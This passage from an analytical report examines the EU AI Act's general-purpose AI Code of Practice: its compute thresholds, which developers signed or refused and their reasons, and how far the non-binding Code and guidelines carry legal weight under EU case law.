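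The most obvious problem with a fixed threshold is that training keeps getting more efficient. Each year developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, so increasingly capable models can stay below the threshold. Training after the main run also weakens the link between compute and ability, because a fairly small amount of it can greatly improve particular skills. According to Erben and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model in this later stage to improve the model's reasoning.

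Models can also do better with more computing time to work on an answer, and the training total excludes that time. Erben and colleagues consider this a matter for the companies that use a model, outside the scope of a threshold for developers. The Safety chapter partly addresses this gap by requiring testers to draw out everything a model can do, but this helps only with models already in the top tier.

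The European Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It kept the measure because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Erben and colleagues add that developers can calculate it before training and that outsiders can check it against a company's hardware. Using compute also concentrates the burden on companies with a lot of money.

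The alternatives also have problems. Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but nobody can run them before a model exists, and a company could train its model to score badly. Cost is easy to understand but hard to define. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, while Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million.

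Some critics of the guidelines accepted compute as a measure for now. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission on the draft, called compute more practical than counting data but asked for an optional test based on capabilities. Researchers working for the Commission have since proposed ways to supplement compute. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines the results of many benchmarks into a simple measure of ability. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* looks at how widely people use a model, since a biased model does more damage when millions rely on it.

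It is harder to agree on whether to raise or lower the threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because a model trained with fewer operations can be just as dangerous. But Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 by August 2026 were very uncertain, with extremes of 25 and 2,007.

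Their proposal fits the Act's definition, which compares each model with the best ones available. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a rival releases a better one. Raising the threshold would be much easier to defend if the Commission also designated dangerous models below it, though it would first have to find them.

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a measure that adjusts details of a law without a full legislative procedure, and it can revise the guidelines even more easily. In April 2026 it still presented the July 2025 text as current, and no revised version seems to have appeared by early December. The AI Office has added answers to common questions, which cover the definition of a general-purpose model and the compute thresholds, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose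 AI models under AI Act*. The July 2025 text is partly out of date because it still mentions the Commission's power to give a code general validity, which no longer exists.

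## Who signed the Code, who refused and why

Providers covered by the guidelines must comply with the Act, but they can choose whether to use the Code to prove that they do. Most leading Western developers signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, xAI signed only the Safety chapter, and the large Chinese developers did not sign.

### The signatories

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the Code. The largest and best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other 14 are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The Commission listed Elon Musk's xAI separately because it signed only one of the Code's three chapters.

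The Safety chapter has no practical effect on most of these companies, because they have no model with systemic risk. CSET named four models in the top tier, from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and all four companies have accepted the chapter. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI also develop large models, but the list does not show which signatories have models in the top tier. For a company like Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator, signing is mainly a promise about documentation and copyright.

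A company that has no such model and does not plan to build one may still sign the Safety chapter. The European Commission then expects it to specify which models it will apply the chapter to. The public list doesn't record who has done this, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how widely companies apply the safety rules. Which companies signed matters much more. The Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it.

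The list has changed since the Commission first published it on 1 August 2025, when Euronews counted 26 companies. In April 2026 the Commission named 28, plus xAI. By September eight of those were no longer listed, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission published no reasons alongside the names. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have decided they were not really model providers. No large developer was removed or withdrew, so the change makes almost no difference to safety.

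### What a company gains and gives up by signing

To sign the Code, a senior executive with the authority to bind the company signs a form and emails it to the AI Office. There is no deadline, although the European Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025. A company can leave out a chapter, but it then loses the benefits of signing for the duties in that chapter. It can also withdraw from the Code at any time. If the AI Office updates the text, it will invite signatories to sign the new version, so signing does not commit a company to future changes.

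The main benefit is a more predictable regulator.

| | A company that signs | A company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | The same | The same |
| How it shows compliance | It follows the Code | It reports its own measures and explains why they are adequate |
| What the Commission concentrates on | Whether the company follows the Code | Whether the company's own measures meet the Act's general duties |
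| Requests for information and access to models | Probably fewer | Possibly more, throughout the model's life |
| Treatment until August 2026 | Presumed good faith if it had not yet implemented everything | No such promise |

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could refuse, but the prospect of more inspections puts some pressure on companies that would rather not sign.

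The European Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith, and wrote that it would not "reproach" them for violating the Act if they failed to implement every commitment immediately. This protected them less than it seems, because the Commission could not fine anyone before 2 August 2026, whether or not they had signed. Its promise to cooperate closely, so that signatories could keep releasing models without delays, was more useful. Some commitments do take time to carry out, such as the cybersecurity measures, which the Commission gave as an example. Since August 2026, its stated policy has been to enforce "full compliance" with fines.

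The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counted 40 measures in the Code, of which 32 are in the Safety chapter, five concern copyright and three concern transparency. A company with a model in the top tier would have to do much of this work anyway under Article 55. Signing adds only what the Code requires beyond the least that the company could otherwise persuade the AI Office to accept. Those extra requirements might include outside evaluators, fixed deadlines and published summaries.

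A signature also gives the Commission a commitment it can cite, even for models not yet available in the EU. In April 2026 Anthropic was discussing its models with the Commission, including cybersecurity models it had not yet released there. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier noted that Anthropic had committed to the Code, and said this involved an obligation to assess and mitigate risks from a service "that may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). A company that had not signed could have replied that the Act did not yet apply to a model it had not placed on the EU market.

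Regnier's wording is awkward for the Commission, which says in its answers to common questions that the Code "does not impose obligations". Regnier may have meant the obligations in the Act. But companies deciding whether to sign could reasonably conclude that the Commission will treat the Code as more than a set of suggestions once they sign.

A company that refuses to sign still has to deal with the Code. Suppose the developer of Alder, the invented model from the previous section, declines because it wants only its own staff to test the model. It must still report its testing methods to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy Article 55. The European Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. The developer could then keep its own methods, but would have to justify each departure from the chapter it had rejected.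 If it didn't use a gap analysis, it would have to find another way to persuade the AI Office.

More requests for information could also be expensive. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) warns that a company may face fines for failing to comply with a request or giving inaccurate answers. The law firm advises companies to decide in advance who will handle requests and check the answers.

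Signing is therefore probably easier than refusing for a company that already does most of what the Code requires. Refusing makes more sense for a company whose methods are very different from the Code's, or one that thinks it could defend doing much less than the Code requires.

### What the signatories said

The signatories' own statements mostly fit this account, though they are also publicity. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign if the AI Board approved the text as it stood. It said that signing would reinforce its existing safety measures, such as its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, and the system cards that describe its major models and their risks. It mainly asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for European start-ups and smaller businesses.

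Most of OpenAI's announcement is about the launch of its European campaign for data centres, AI in schools and partnerships with governments. A company that hopes to sell to European governments has a good reason to be seen accepting European rules, and OpenAI was still pointing out in 2026 that it had been the first US company to sign. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that the company also set out in July 2026 how its safety practices align with the Code.

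Anthropic was more positive about the safety rules. It wrote that the Frameworks the Code requires would build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its own safety commitments. It had a reservation about flexibility, arguing that the industry was still working out how to assess systemic risks. The company had revised its own policy several times in under two years, most recently to clarify which attackers one of its security standards covers.

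That is a fair point about a young field, though the Safety chapter already accommodates it by letting companies update their Frameworks.

Google was the least enthusiastic of the three. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said that the final text was better than earlier versions, but that the Act and the Code still risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. It signed all three chapters despite specific concerns about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

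Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still needed to read the documents. He also welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with the industry (interview republished in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*).

Smaller companies had different reasons. The German developer Aleph Alpha, which took part in the drafting, wrote in *A Signature and a Stance* that it valued legal certainty, enforcement through dialogue, duties that depend on a company's size, and transparency towards companies that build on a model. The Code is presumably less of a burden for Aleph Alpha than for Google, since it simplifies many commitments for small companies.

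### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He complained that the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He did not specify which measures.

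The complaint about uncertainty has some basis. The Safety chapter relies on loosely defined words such as "necessary" and "appropriate". According to Freshfields, the Copyright chapter requires companies to respect machine-readable opt-outs from copyright holders, including some that use technical protocols standards bodies have yet to adopt. Companies can't yet know what following those protocols will involve.

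But refusing to sign removes little of this uncertainty, because most of it comes from the Act, which is vaguer than the Code on points such as attackers and deadlines. A company that wanted certainty above all would normally prefer the Code. Meta's argument is stronger if it means that signatories take on promises on top of their legal duties and can't be sure how strictly the Commission will interpret them. Regnier's comment about Anthropic gives some support to that version of the argument.

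The European Commission answers the charge of overreach by saying that the Code neither creates new duties nor extends existing ones. This is correct in law, since nobody has to sign, but it doesn't really address Kaplan's objection, which was to the content of the measures. Some of them do go beyond the wording of the Act. Article 55 does not mention a board committee for systemic risk, free access for outside researchers or published summaries. Other measures only add detail to an existing duty. For example, the Act requires adversarial testing, and someone has to decide how skilled the testers should be.

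"Far beyond" is therefore an exaggeration, at least for the Safety chapter. The drafters had also removed or softened several of the stricter parts before Meta refused. Freshfields points out that the third draft would have required companies to meet the RAND SL3 security level or an equivalent. The research organisation RAND designed that level to protect model weights from well-resourced non-state attackers. In the final text, SL3 is only an optional reference point.

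Kaplan also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses asked the Commission to "stop the clock". ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* names Airbus, BNP Paribas and TotalEnergies among the companies calling for a two-year delay. They wanted to postpone the Act itself. Meta could not delay any of its legal duties by refusing to sign the Code.

The Safety chapter would apply to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues estimate that the model's training compute was about four times the threshold for the top tier. But because it is an older model, it does not have to comply with the Act until August 2027, so refusing to sign the Code carried little immediate risk for Meta with respect to that model.

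Meta may also have refused because it has released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. The Safety chapter's requirements for robust safeguards and for recalling a dangerous model are far harder to meet once the weights are public. This is a guess, since Kaplan's statement doesn't make the argument, but it would be a stronger objection than the ones in the statement. It would still be a reason not to release the weights of the most dangerous models, rather than a reason to think the chapter is wrong.

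Meta had still not signed the General-Purpose AI Code by September 2026. In July 2026 it did sign a separate code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, though it again warned about regulatory complexity. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) explains that this second code supports Article 50 of the Act. Meta evidently doesn't object in principle to voluntary codes under the Act, so it probably refused to sign the General-Purpose AI Code in 2025 because of its content, its timing, or both.

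Whether or not it signs the Code, a model provider can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $56.31 billion, according to PPC Land. If revenue stayed at that level for a full year, Meta's maximum fine would be about $6.8 billion.

### xAI signs one chapter

On 31 July 2025, two days before the duties took effect, xAI said it would sign the Safety chapter because it "supports AI safety". It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions a clear overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

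The charge of overreach is easier to defend here than in Meta's case. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs. The Copyright chapter stays close to that in requiring a written policy and web crawlers that obey opt-outs. Its ban on getting around paywalls largely repeats existing law.

Two other measures go further by requiring companies to use technical safeguards that prevent their models from reproducing protected training material, and to set up a way for rightsholders to complain. Any serious copyright policy would arguably cover a model's outputs, but it is harder to find a basis in the Act for the complaint system. Freshfields also notes that the final text replaced the March draft's "best efforts" with firm commitments throughout the Copyright chapter, while streamlining the Safety chapter.

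xAI's rejection of the Transparency chapter is harder to explain. The chapter's three measures require a signatory to record standard information about each model, keep it for ten years and make sure it is accurate. The signatory must also answer justified questions from companies that build on the model, normally within 14 days. This takes some work, but Article 53 of the AI Act directly requires much of it.

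xAI still has to meet the duties behind the two chapters it did not sign. The European Commission states that xAI must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by "alternative adequate means". In practice, xAI has to explain to the AI Office why its own approach to documentation and copyright satisfies Article 53.

xAI can apparently fill in the Code's documentation form without signing the transparency chapter. It would have to explain more about how it meets its copyright duties, for example if it chose not to have a complaint system. For its safety duties, it keeps the benefits of signing, and these duties are probably more demanding than the other two sets for a company with models in the top tier.

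### The missing Chinese developers

Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are absent from the European Commission's list of signatories. None of them seems to have published a refusal like Meta's, so any account of their reasons is a guess. They may see little to gain from closer contact with a European regulator, or may be reluctant to give a foreign government unredacted reports on their best models. They may also consider the European market less important than Google or Microsoft do.

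Not signing the Code does not exempt these companies from the Act. If one of them places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, the AI Office has to find out from scratch how the company manages its risks. That will be hard when the company has no large European office and the model's weights are already on thousands of computers.

The gap also weakens the Code for its signatories. A European business can choose a Chinese model whose developer has made no commitments under the Safety chapter, and may pay less for it. If signatories lose customers that way, they will have a reason to ask for a weaker Code.

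### How much did copyright matter?

The copyright measures are a small part of the Code, but they drew a large share of the specific complaints. Copyright is the one subject that xAI singled out, it comes first among Google's concerns, and the trade association CCIA thought parts of the chapter had got worse in the final version. xAI probably did not sign the full Code because of the Copyright chapter.

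The copyright chapter probably doesn't explain Meta's refusal. Companies can sign the chapters separately, so Meta could have accepted only the safety rules, as xAI did two weeks later. The copyright measures are also not especially hard on developers who publish their weights. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, an addition to the final text requires open-source developers to "alert users" in the model's documentation not to infringe copyright. So Meta either objected to the Safety chapter too or did not want to endorse any part of a regime it was campaigning against.

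Google objected to the copyright rules much as xAI did but signed the whole Code, which suggests that such objections are rarely decisive by themselves. Google may place more value on good relations with the Commission, which regulates many of its other businesses.

Dividing the Code into separate chapters almost certainly helped the safety rules in xAI's case. The company considered the copyright provisions an overreach, and its statement suggests that it would have rejected a single document that combined them with the safety commitments. One of the few companies for which the safety commitments were written would then not have signed them.

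The arrangement was risky because it also allowed a company with a very capable model to sign the two easier chapters and leave out the safety one. The Commission's list shows no company that has done so. The arrangement disadvantaged rightsholders and businesses that build on xAI's models, because they have to rely on whatever xAI can persuade the AI Office to accept.

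## The legal force of a voluntary code and non-binding guidelines

A company that signs the Code makes promises to the Commission, but the AI Act does not turn those promises into legal duties. The promises get their legal effect mainly from Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which let providers use a code to show compliance, and from one sentence on fines in Article 101. The guidelines do not bind companies either, but EU case law makes it hard for the Commission to ignore its own guidelines.

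### What following the Code proves

Article 55(2) gives the provider of a model with systemic risk three ways to show that it meets its four duties. It can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Once there is a standard, it can follow that instead and gain a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not provide. It can also demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Article 53(4) offers the same options for the duties on documentation and copyright.

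The Act doesn't specify how much a company proves by relying on a code. The Code's objectives, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concluded that the Code "does not provide legal certainty". That is correct, but adherence can still be strong evidence of compliance.

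Suppose the company behind Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, follows every commitment in the Code, but the Commission still thinks its limit of 10 extra deaths a year is far too high. If a harmonised standard had allowed that limit, the Commission would first have to overcome a presumption that the company complies. The Code creates no such presumption, so the Commission can argue directly that the company has not mitigated the risk as Article 55 requires. The company could defend itself with its Framework, test results and Model Report. It would not have to prove its innocence, because the Commission must prove a breach before it can impose a fine, but following the Code would give it no special protection.

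The Commission would more likely argue that the company had applied the Code badly. The chapter requires "appropriate" tiers and a justification for accepting the risks, so a regulator who dislikes the result can usually find a commitment that the company arguably failed to meet.

Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, because Article 101 does not list it as a ground for a fine. The article allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act. The Commission can also fine one that ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to a model for evaluation, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. If Larch's company reported the theft of its weights after eight days instead of five, it would break the Code, but the Commission could fine it only if eight days was also an "undue delay" under Article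 55. The company would find it hard to deny that the delay was undue, since it accepted five days as workable when it signed.

Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account the commitments a company has made in a code when it sets a fine. According to Orrick, the guidelines treat adherence as a possible mitigating factor. The article itself does not specify whether commitments should raise or lower a fine, so a signatory that promised outside evaluation and knowingly skipped it could presumably be treated more harshly than a company that never promised it. The Commission has not said how large a reduction might be, and the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase any fine it imposes. The July 2026 amendment did not change Article 101, based on the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, which shows no changes between Articles 99 and 111.

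Article 56(7) of the AI Act lets providers without a systemic-risk model limit their adherence to the Code to the Article 53 duties. The legal scholar Gustavo Gil Gasiola, in Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), took this to suggest that only those providers may sign only part of the Code. He also warned that insisting on full adoption would conflict with the Code's voluntary nature and discourage companies from signing.

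The Commission has since accepted xAI's signature on the Safety chapter alone, although xAI has had a model in the top tier. This is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 56(7), but the policy is sensible and few people have an interest in contesting it.

### The adequacy assessments of August 2025

Article 56(6) originally required the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish the result. The Commission, which includes the AI Office, published its opinion on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect. It found that the Code "adequately covers" these duties, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

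Under the opinion, the Board was to publish a separate assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Board reached the same conclusion.

Article 56 calls for performance indicators where appropriate, but the experts dropped them in the third draft. According to CADE, the Commission acknowledged this gap but considered the reporting commitments adequate for the time being. That was lenient, because a report shows what one company did, whereas a common indicator would also allow comparisons between companies. The Commission kept the option of reassessing the Code later.

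The opinion covers the Code's text, not any company's conduct, so a signatory with a weak Framework can't rely on the finding that the Code is adequate when properly followed. The Commission also emphasised that signatories must still meet their obligations under other EU laws, especially copyright law, so a publisher could still sue a signatory for infringement.

Under the EU treaties, opinions have no binding force, but this opinion separates the Code from an ordinary industry pledge. Under recital 41 of the July 2026 amendment, providers should be able to rely on codes that have passed this assessment.

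### What changed in July 2026

MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reproduces the original Article 56(6), which also let the Commission give a code "general validity" by implementing act. To do so, the Commission would have had to use the examination procedure, in which a committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft act.

The Act never defined "general validity". The EU's data protection regulation uses the same phrase for codes of conduct but does not oblige companies to join them, so general validity probably would not have made the Code binding on Meta. It would, however, have backed the Code with a binding act, which courts could have reviewed and signatories could have relied on with more confidence than on an opinion.

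Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 removed the power. The legislators wanted to keep implementing acts of this kind only where they are "strictly necessary", and recital 41 gives the limited legal effect of codes as a reason not to have them for codes. The Commission seems never to have used the power, so signatories lost only a potential benefit.

The Board lost more, because it used to assess a code alongside the AI Office and now gives an opinion of which the Commission must take "utmost account". The Commission can disagree with the Board but would need good reasons. Member states have therefore lost both their vote on approval and their equal part in the assessment, which matters because the code's drafters were not elected.

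The amendment also left Articles 53(4) and 55(2) unchanged, so they still refer to companies that do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one no longer exists. The most sensible reading is that "approved" now means "assessed as adequate".

Recital 41 contains a plainer mistake. In the Official Journal, it refers to providers' right to rely on codes under Article 53(4) and Article 54(2), but Article 54(2) concerns the representatives whom non-European providers must appoint in the EU. The legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2). The slip should be harmless, because a recital cannot override an article and Article 55(2) itself gives providers the right.

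### The power to write binding rules

The amendment replaced only paragraph 6 of Article 56. Paragraph 9, the fallback that lets the Commission adopt binding common rules if it finds a code inadequate, is still in force. Recital 41 refers to removing the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts, but it cites paragraph 6, not paragraph 9. The legislators also kept a very similar fallback in the new Article 50(7), for codes on labelling AI-generated content, so they evidently didn't object to such powers in general.

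The deadline of 2 August 2025 in paragraph 9 seems to apply only if no code has been finished. The Commission could find the Code inadequate after that date, since it and the Board must regularly monitor whether the Code achieves its objectives. If advances in AI made the Safety chapter obsolete and the experts could not agree on a new version, the Commission could declare the Code inadequate and write its own rules, which would bind every provider, including those that never signed the Code.

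Paragraph 9 doesn't let the Commission make a code binding if it considers that code adequate. To impose the Safety chapter on Meta by this route, the Commission would first have to find the Code inadequate, after assuring more than 20 signatories that it was adequate.

### How far the guidelines bind the Commission

Lawyers call texts like the Code and the guidelines soft law. The legal scholar Francis Snyder defined soft law in the 1990s as rules of conduct that in principle have no legally binding force but may still have practical effects. No EU court seems to have ruled on the Code or the guidelines yet, so we have to infer how courts would likely treat them from cases in other fields.

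The most important case for the guidelines is *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P), which the Court of Justice decided in 2005. The Commission had fined a cartel of heating-pipe makers, using its published guidelines on calculating fines. The Court held that such guidelines are not rules of law that the Commission must always follow, but that by publishing them, the Commission limits its own discretion. It can't depart from them in a particular case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. Departing from them may also breach companies' legitimate expectations, meaning their justified trust in what an authority has told them.

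The AI guidelines, on which the Commission bases its enforcement, fit this description well. Suppose a small company trains Alder, the invented model with 400 billion parameters, on another trillion tokens, using far less than a third of the original compute, and does nothing else that changes the model's risks. If the Commission fined the company for failing to act as a provider, the company would probably win by citing the one-third test and arguing that the Commission had treated it differently from everyone else.

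The harder case is someone who uses a tiny amount of compute to remove Alder's safeguards. Under *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Commission could depart from the one-third test if it gave a good explanation. It could cite the guidelines' call for a case-by-case assessment, while the modifier could cite the stricter wording of the FAQ. The principle that protects companies from arbitrary treatment would therefore also protect someone who had made a model less safe.

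The Commission's own guidelines bind it only to a limited extent. The pipe makers had formed their cartel before the Commission published its guidelines on fines, but the Court still allowed the Commission to apply them because a prudent company should have foreseen that fines might rise. Companies cannot expect a policy to last forever. The Commission can revise the AI guidelines, and a company that has planned around the present thresholds will have little ground for complaint if they change for the future.

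The Code is a less obvious case because the Commission didn't write it. But the Commission has published its own policy on the Code, including a promise of leniency towards signatories in the first year. A company can invoke legitimate expectations only if an authority gave it precise, unconditional and consistent assurances, and the promise seems to come close to meeting that standard.

The Commission's assurance to signatories for the first year could still have some value now that the year is over. Under Article 101, the size of a fine depends partly on how long the breach lasted. If the Commission tried to count the months before August 2026, a signatory that had been implementing the Code in good faith could rely on the assurance, but a company that had refused to sign could not.

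### Whether a company can challenge the texts

*Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P), from 2018, suggests that a company would fail if it challenged the guidelines in court without waiting to be fined. Belgium had asked the EU courts to annul a Commission recommendation on protecting people who gamble online. The Court of Justice refused to hear the case because the recommendation was not intended to have binding effects. The Court looks at a text's wording, content and context as well as its label, and would review a recommendation that in fact imposed obligations.

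Michal Bobek, the advocate general who advised the Court in that case, had recommended a broader test, under which a text can have legal effects if the people it addresses would reasonably feel bound to follow it, for example because they expect pressure or penalties. A challenge to the AI guidelines would have a fair chance under his test, since the Commission that wrote them also decides whom to fine. It has very little chance under the test the Court used, because the guidelines expressly do not bind providers and mostly consist of indicative criteria.

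Non-binding guidelines can be challenged indirectly. In *FBF* (C-911/19), from 2021, the French banking federation objected to European Banking Authority guidelines on retail banking products, so it went to a French court to contest the French regulator's announcement that it would comply with them. The Court of Justice held that nobody could seek the annulment of the guidelines directly, but that a national court could ask it whether they were valid. It then examined closely whether the authority had stayed within its powers, and found that it had.

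That route is harder for providers of AI models to use. The federation could use it because a national regulator had applied the guidelines to the banks. Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, so there is usually no national decision to contest. A question about the guidelines could still reach the Court of Justice through a private lawsuit, but a company can't easily arrange one.

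A company that disputes the guidelines would normally have to wait for a decision addressed to it, such as a fine or a designation, then ask the General Court to annul that decision on the ground that the guidelines misread the Act. The pipe makers did much the same when they challenged the fining guidelines in their appeals. This is a real remedy, but it comes too late for a developer that wants a judge to decide, before a training run, whether the Commission counts compute correctly.

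The Code is even harder to challenge in court, since the EU courts review acts of EU bodies and independent experts wrote the Code. A challenger would have to target the adequacy opinion instead, arguing that it had a legal effect because it let companies use the Code to show compliance under Article 55(2). That argument is reasonable but would probably fail, as the opinion still leaves companies free to prove compliance in other ways.

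A civil society group that considers the Code too weak is less able to challenge it in court than any company, because the group will never receive a fine to appeal against. EU law generally lets private parties challenge measures addressed to others only if the measures concern them directly and individually. As a result, almost nobody who thinks the Commission and the Board assessed the Code too generously in August 2025 can challenge that assessment in court.

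### What judges must take into account

Soft law also matters in disputes that do not involve the Commission. *Grimaldi* (C-322/88), decided in 1989, concerned a worker in Belgium who wanted compensation for a hand condition. Belgium's list of occupational diseases did not include the condition, so he relied on Commission recommendations on the subject. The Court of Justice held that the recommendations gave him no rights he could enforce, but that national courts must take recommendations into consideration, especially when they help to interpret national measures that implement them or when they supplement binding EU rules.

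The AI guidelines supplement a binding law in this way. Suppose a hospital sues a software company that had modified Alder, and part of the case depends on whether the company had become a provider under the Act. Under *Grimaldi*, the judge should consider the guidelines' one-third test but may reject it. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in the guidelines, and a national judge can ask it to do so.

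The guidelines could help to show that the software company had duties under the AI Act, but the hospital would need another law to claim damages. The Commission expressly excluded other EU laws, including those on liability, from the guidelines.

*Grimaldi* doesn't clearly extend to the Code, because it concerned recommendations by an EU institution. A judge could still use the Code as evidence of what a careful developer does, as judges often do with industry standards. Gasiola expected that the Code could serve as a "regulatory benchmark" even if some companies did not adopt it. A claimant's lawyer might then compare a developer's tests with Appendix 3, even if the developer had never signed the Code.

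If the Commission fines a provider, the case goes to the EU courts, which are not bound by the guidelines either. The courts interpret the Act for themselves but are more reluctant to question complex technical assessments. A company would therefore have a better chance of showing that the Commission misread the word "provider" than that it misjudged a model's ability to help build a weapon.

### Why a harmonised standard would carry more weight

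Harmonised standards resemble the Code in that private bodies write them and following them is usually voluntary. The 2016 case *James Elliott* (C-613/14) shows how they differ. An Irish builder had used crushed rock under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin, which cracked because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The contract referred to an Irish standard based on a European harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a document written by a private standards body.

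The Court held that it could, because the harmonised standard was part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard and supervised its development. The EU had published a reference to it in the Official Journal, which gave it legal effect by creating a presumption of conformity for products that met it.

Some of that reasoning fits the Code. The AI Office convened the experts, organised their work and advised them on the law, and the Commission assessed the result. But following the Code creates no presumption of conformity, which was the feature that mattered most. Before July 2026, a lawyer could have argued that an implementing act giving the Code general validity would bring it into EU law. The amendment ruled that out, and recital 41 makes any similar argument much weaker.

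| Text | Does it bind companies? | What a company gains by following it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | No | An argument based on equal treatment or legitimate expectations if the Commission departs from them |
| Code | No | Evidence of compliance, which the Commission must weigh |
| Harmonised standard | No | A presumption of conformity |
| Common rules under Article 56(9) | Yes | Compliance with those rules |

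In practice, the Code and a standard may differ less than the table suggests. If the Commission fined a signatory that had followed the Code faithfully, it would have to explain why measures it had called adequate were not good enough. It could do so if the case revealed a danger nobody had foreseen. Otherwise a court would probably be sceptical, even without a formal presumption of conformity.

### Is the Code voluntary in practice?

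Several lawyers doubted from the start that companies had a real choice. *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, described the final text as "something far closer to a baseline" for proving compliance. It warned of a two-tier system, in which signatories would be shielded for a year while companies that refused faced legal risk immediately. The warning was exaggerated, because the Commission could not fine anyone during that year.

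A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* argued that refusing to sign the code is "putting a target on your back". The speaker said the Commission could start asking companies that refused for information in September 2025 and have a case ready when its powers to fine took effect. The speaker also said the Commission had first offered the grace period to providers in private and admitted it only after press reports.

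The guidelines have drawn similar criticism. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* called them technically non-binding but a "de facto standard for compliance". Companies have even less choice about the guidelines than about the code, because they cannot opt out of the Commission's interpretation of the law.

Companies also face a less visible pressure from the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up to apply the Code consistently and which the AI Office chairs. Many of the chapter's terms are vague, and taskforce members can help define what they mean in practice. A company outside the taskforce may later have to compare its own measures with an interpretation that its competitors discussed with the regulator. The best argument that the Code is voluntary in name only is that companies can feel strong pressure to follow it but, because it is soft law, would find it difficult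 to challenge in court.

The other side has the stronger formal argument. Nothing in the AI Act penalises a company for not signing. By contrast, under recital 104 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the Commission may consider a very large platform's unexplained refusal to join a code of conduct when it decides whether the platform broke the law. The AI Act has no such recital for general-purpose models. A signatory can also withdraw at any time. In 2026 the legislators could easily have strengthened the Code but chose to limit its legal effect.

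Much of the pressure that critics attribute to the Code would exist without it. Article 55 would still require a company to test its model and mitigate the risks, and the AI Office would still ask how it did so. The company would have to answer without knowing what the regulator considered adequate. Extra requests for information can burden a company that doesn't sign the Code, but they follow naturally from telling the regulator less. They would become coercive if the Commission used them to punish a refusal to sign, for example by repeatedly questioning a company that had already given a full explanation.

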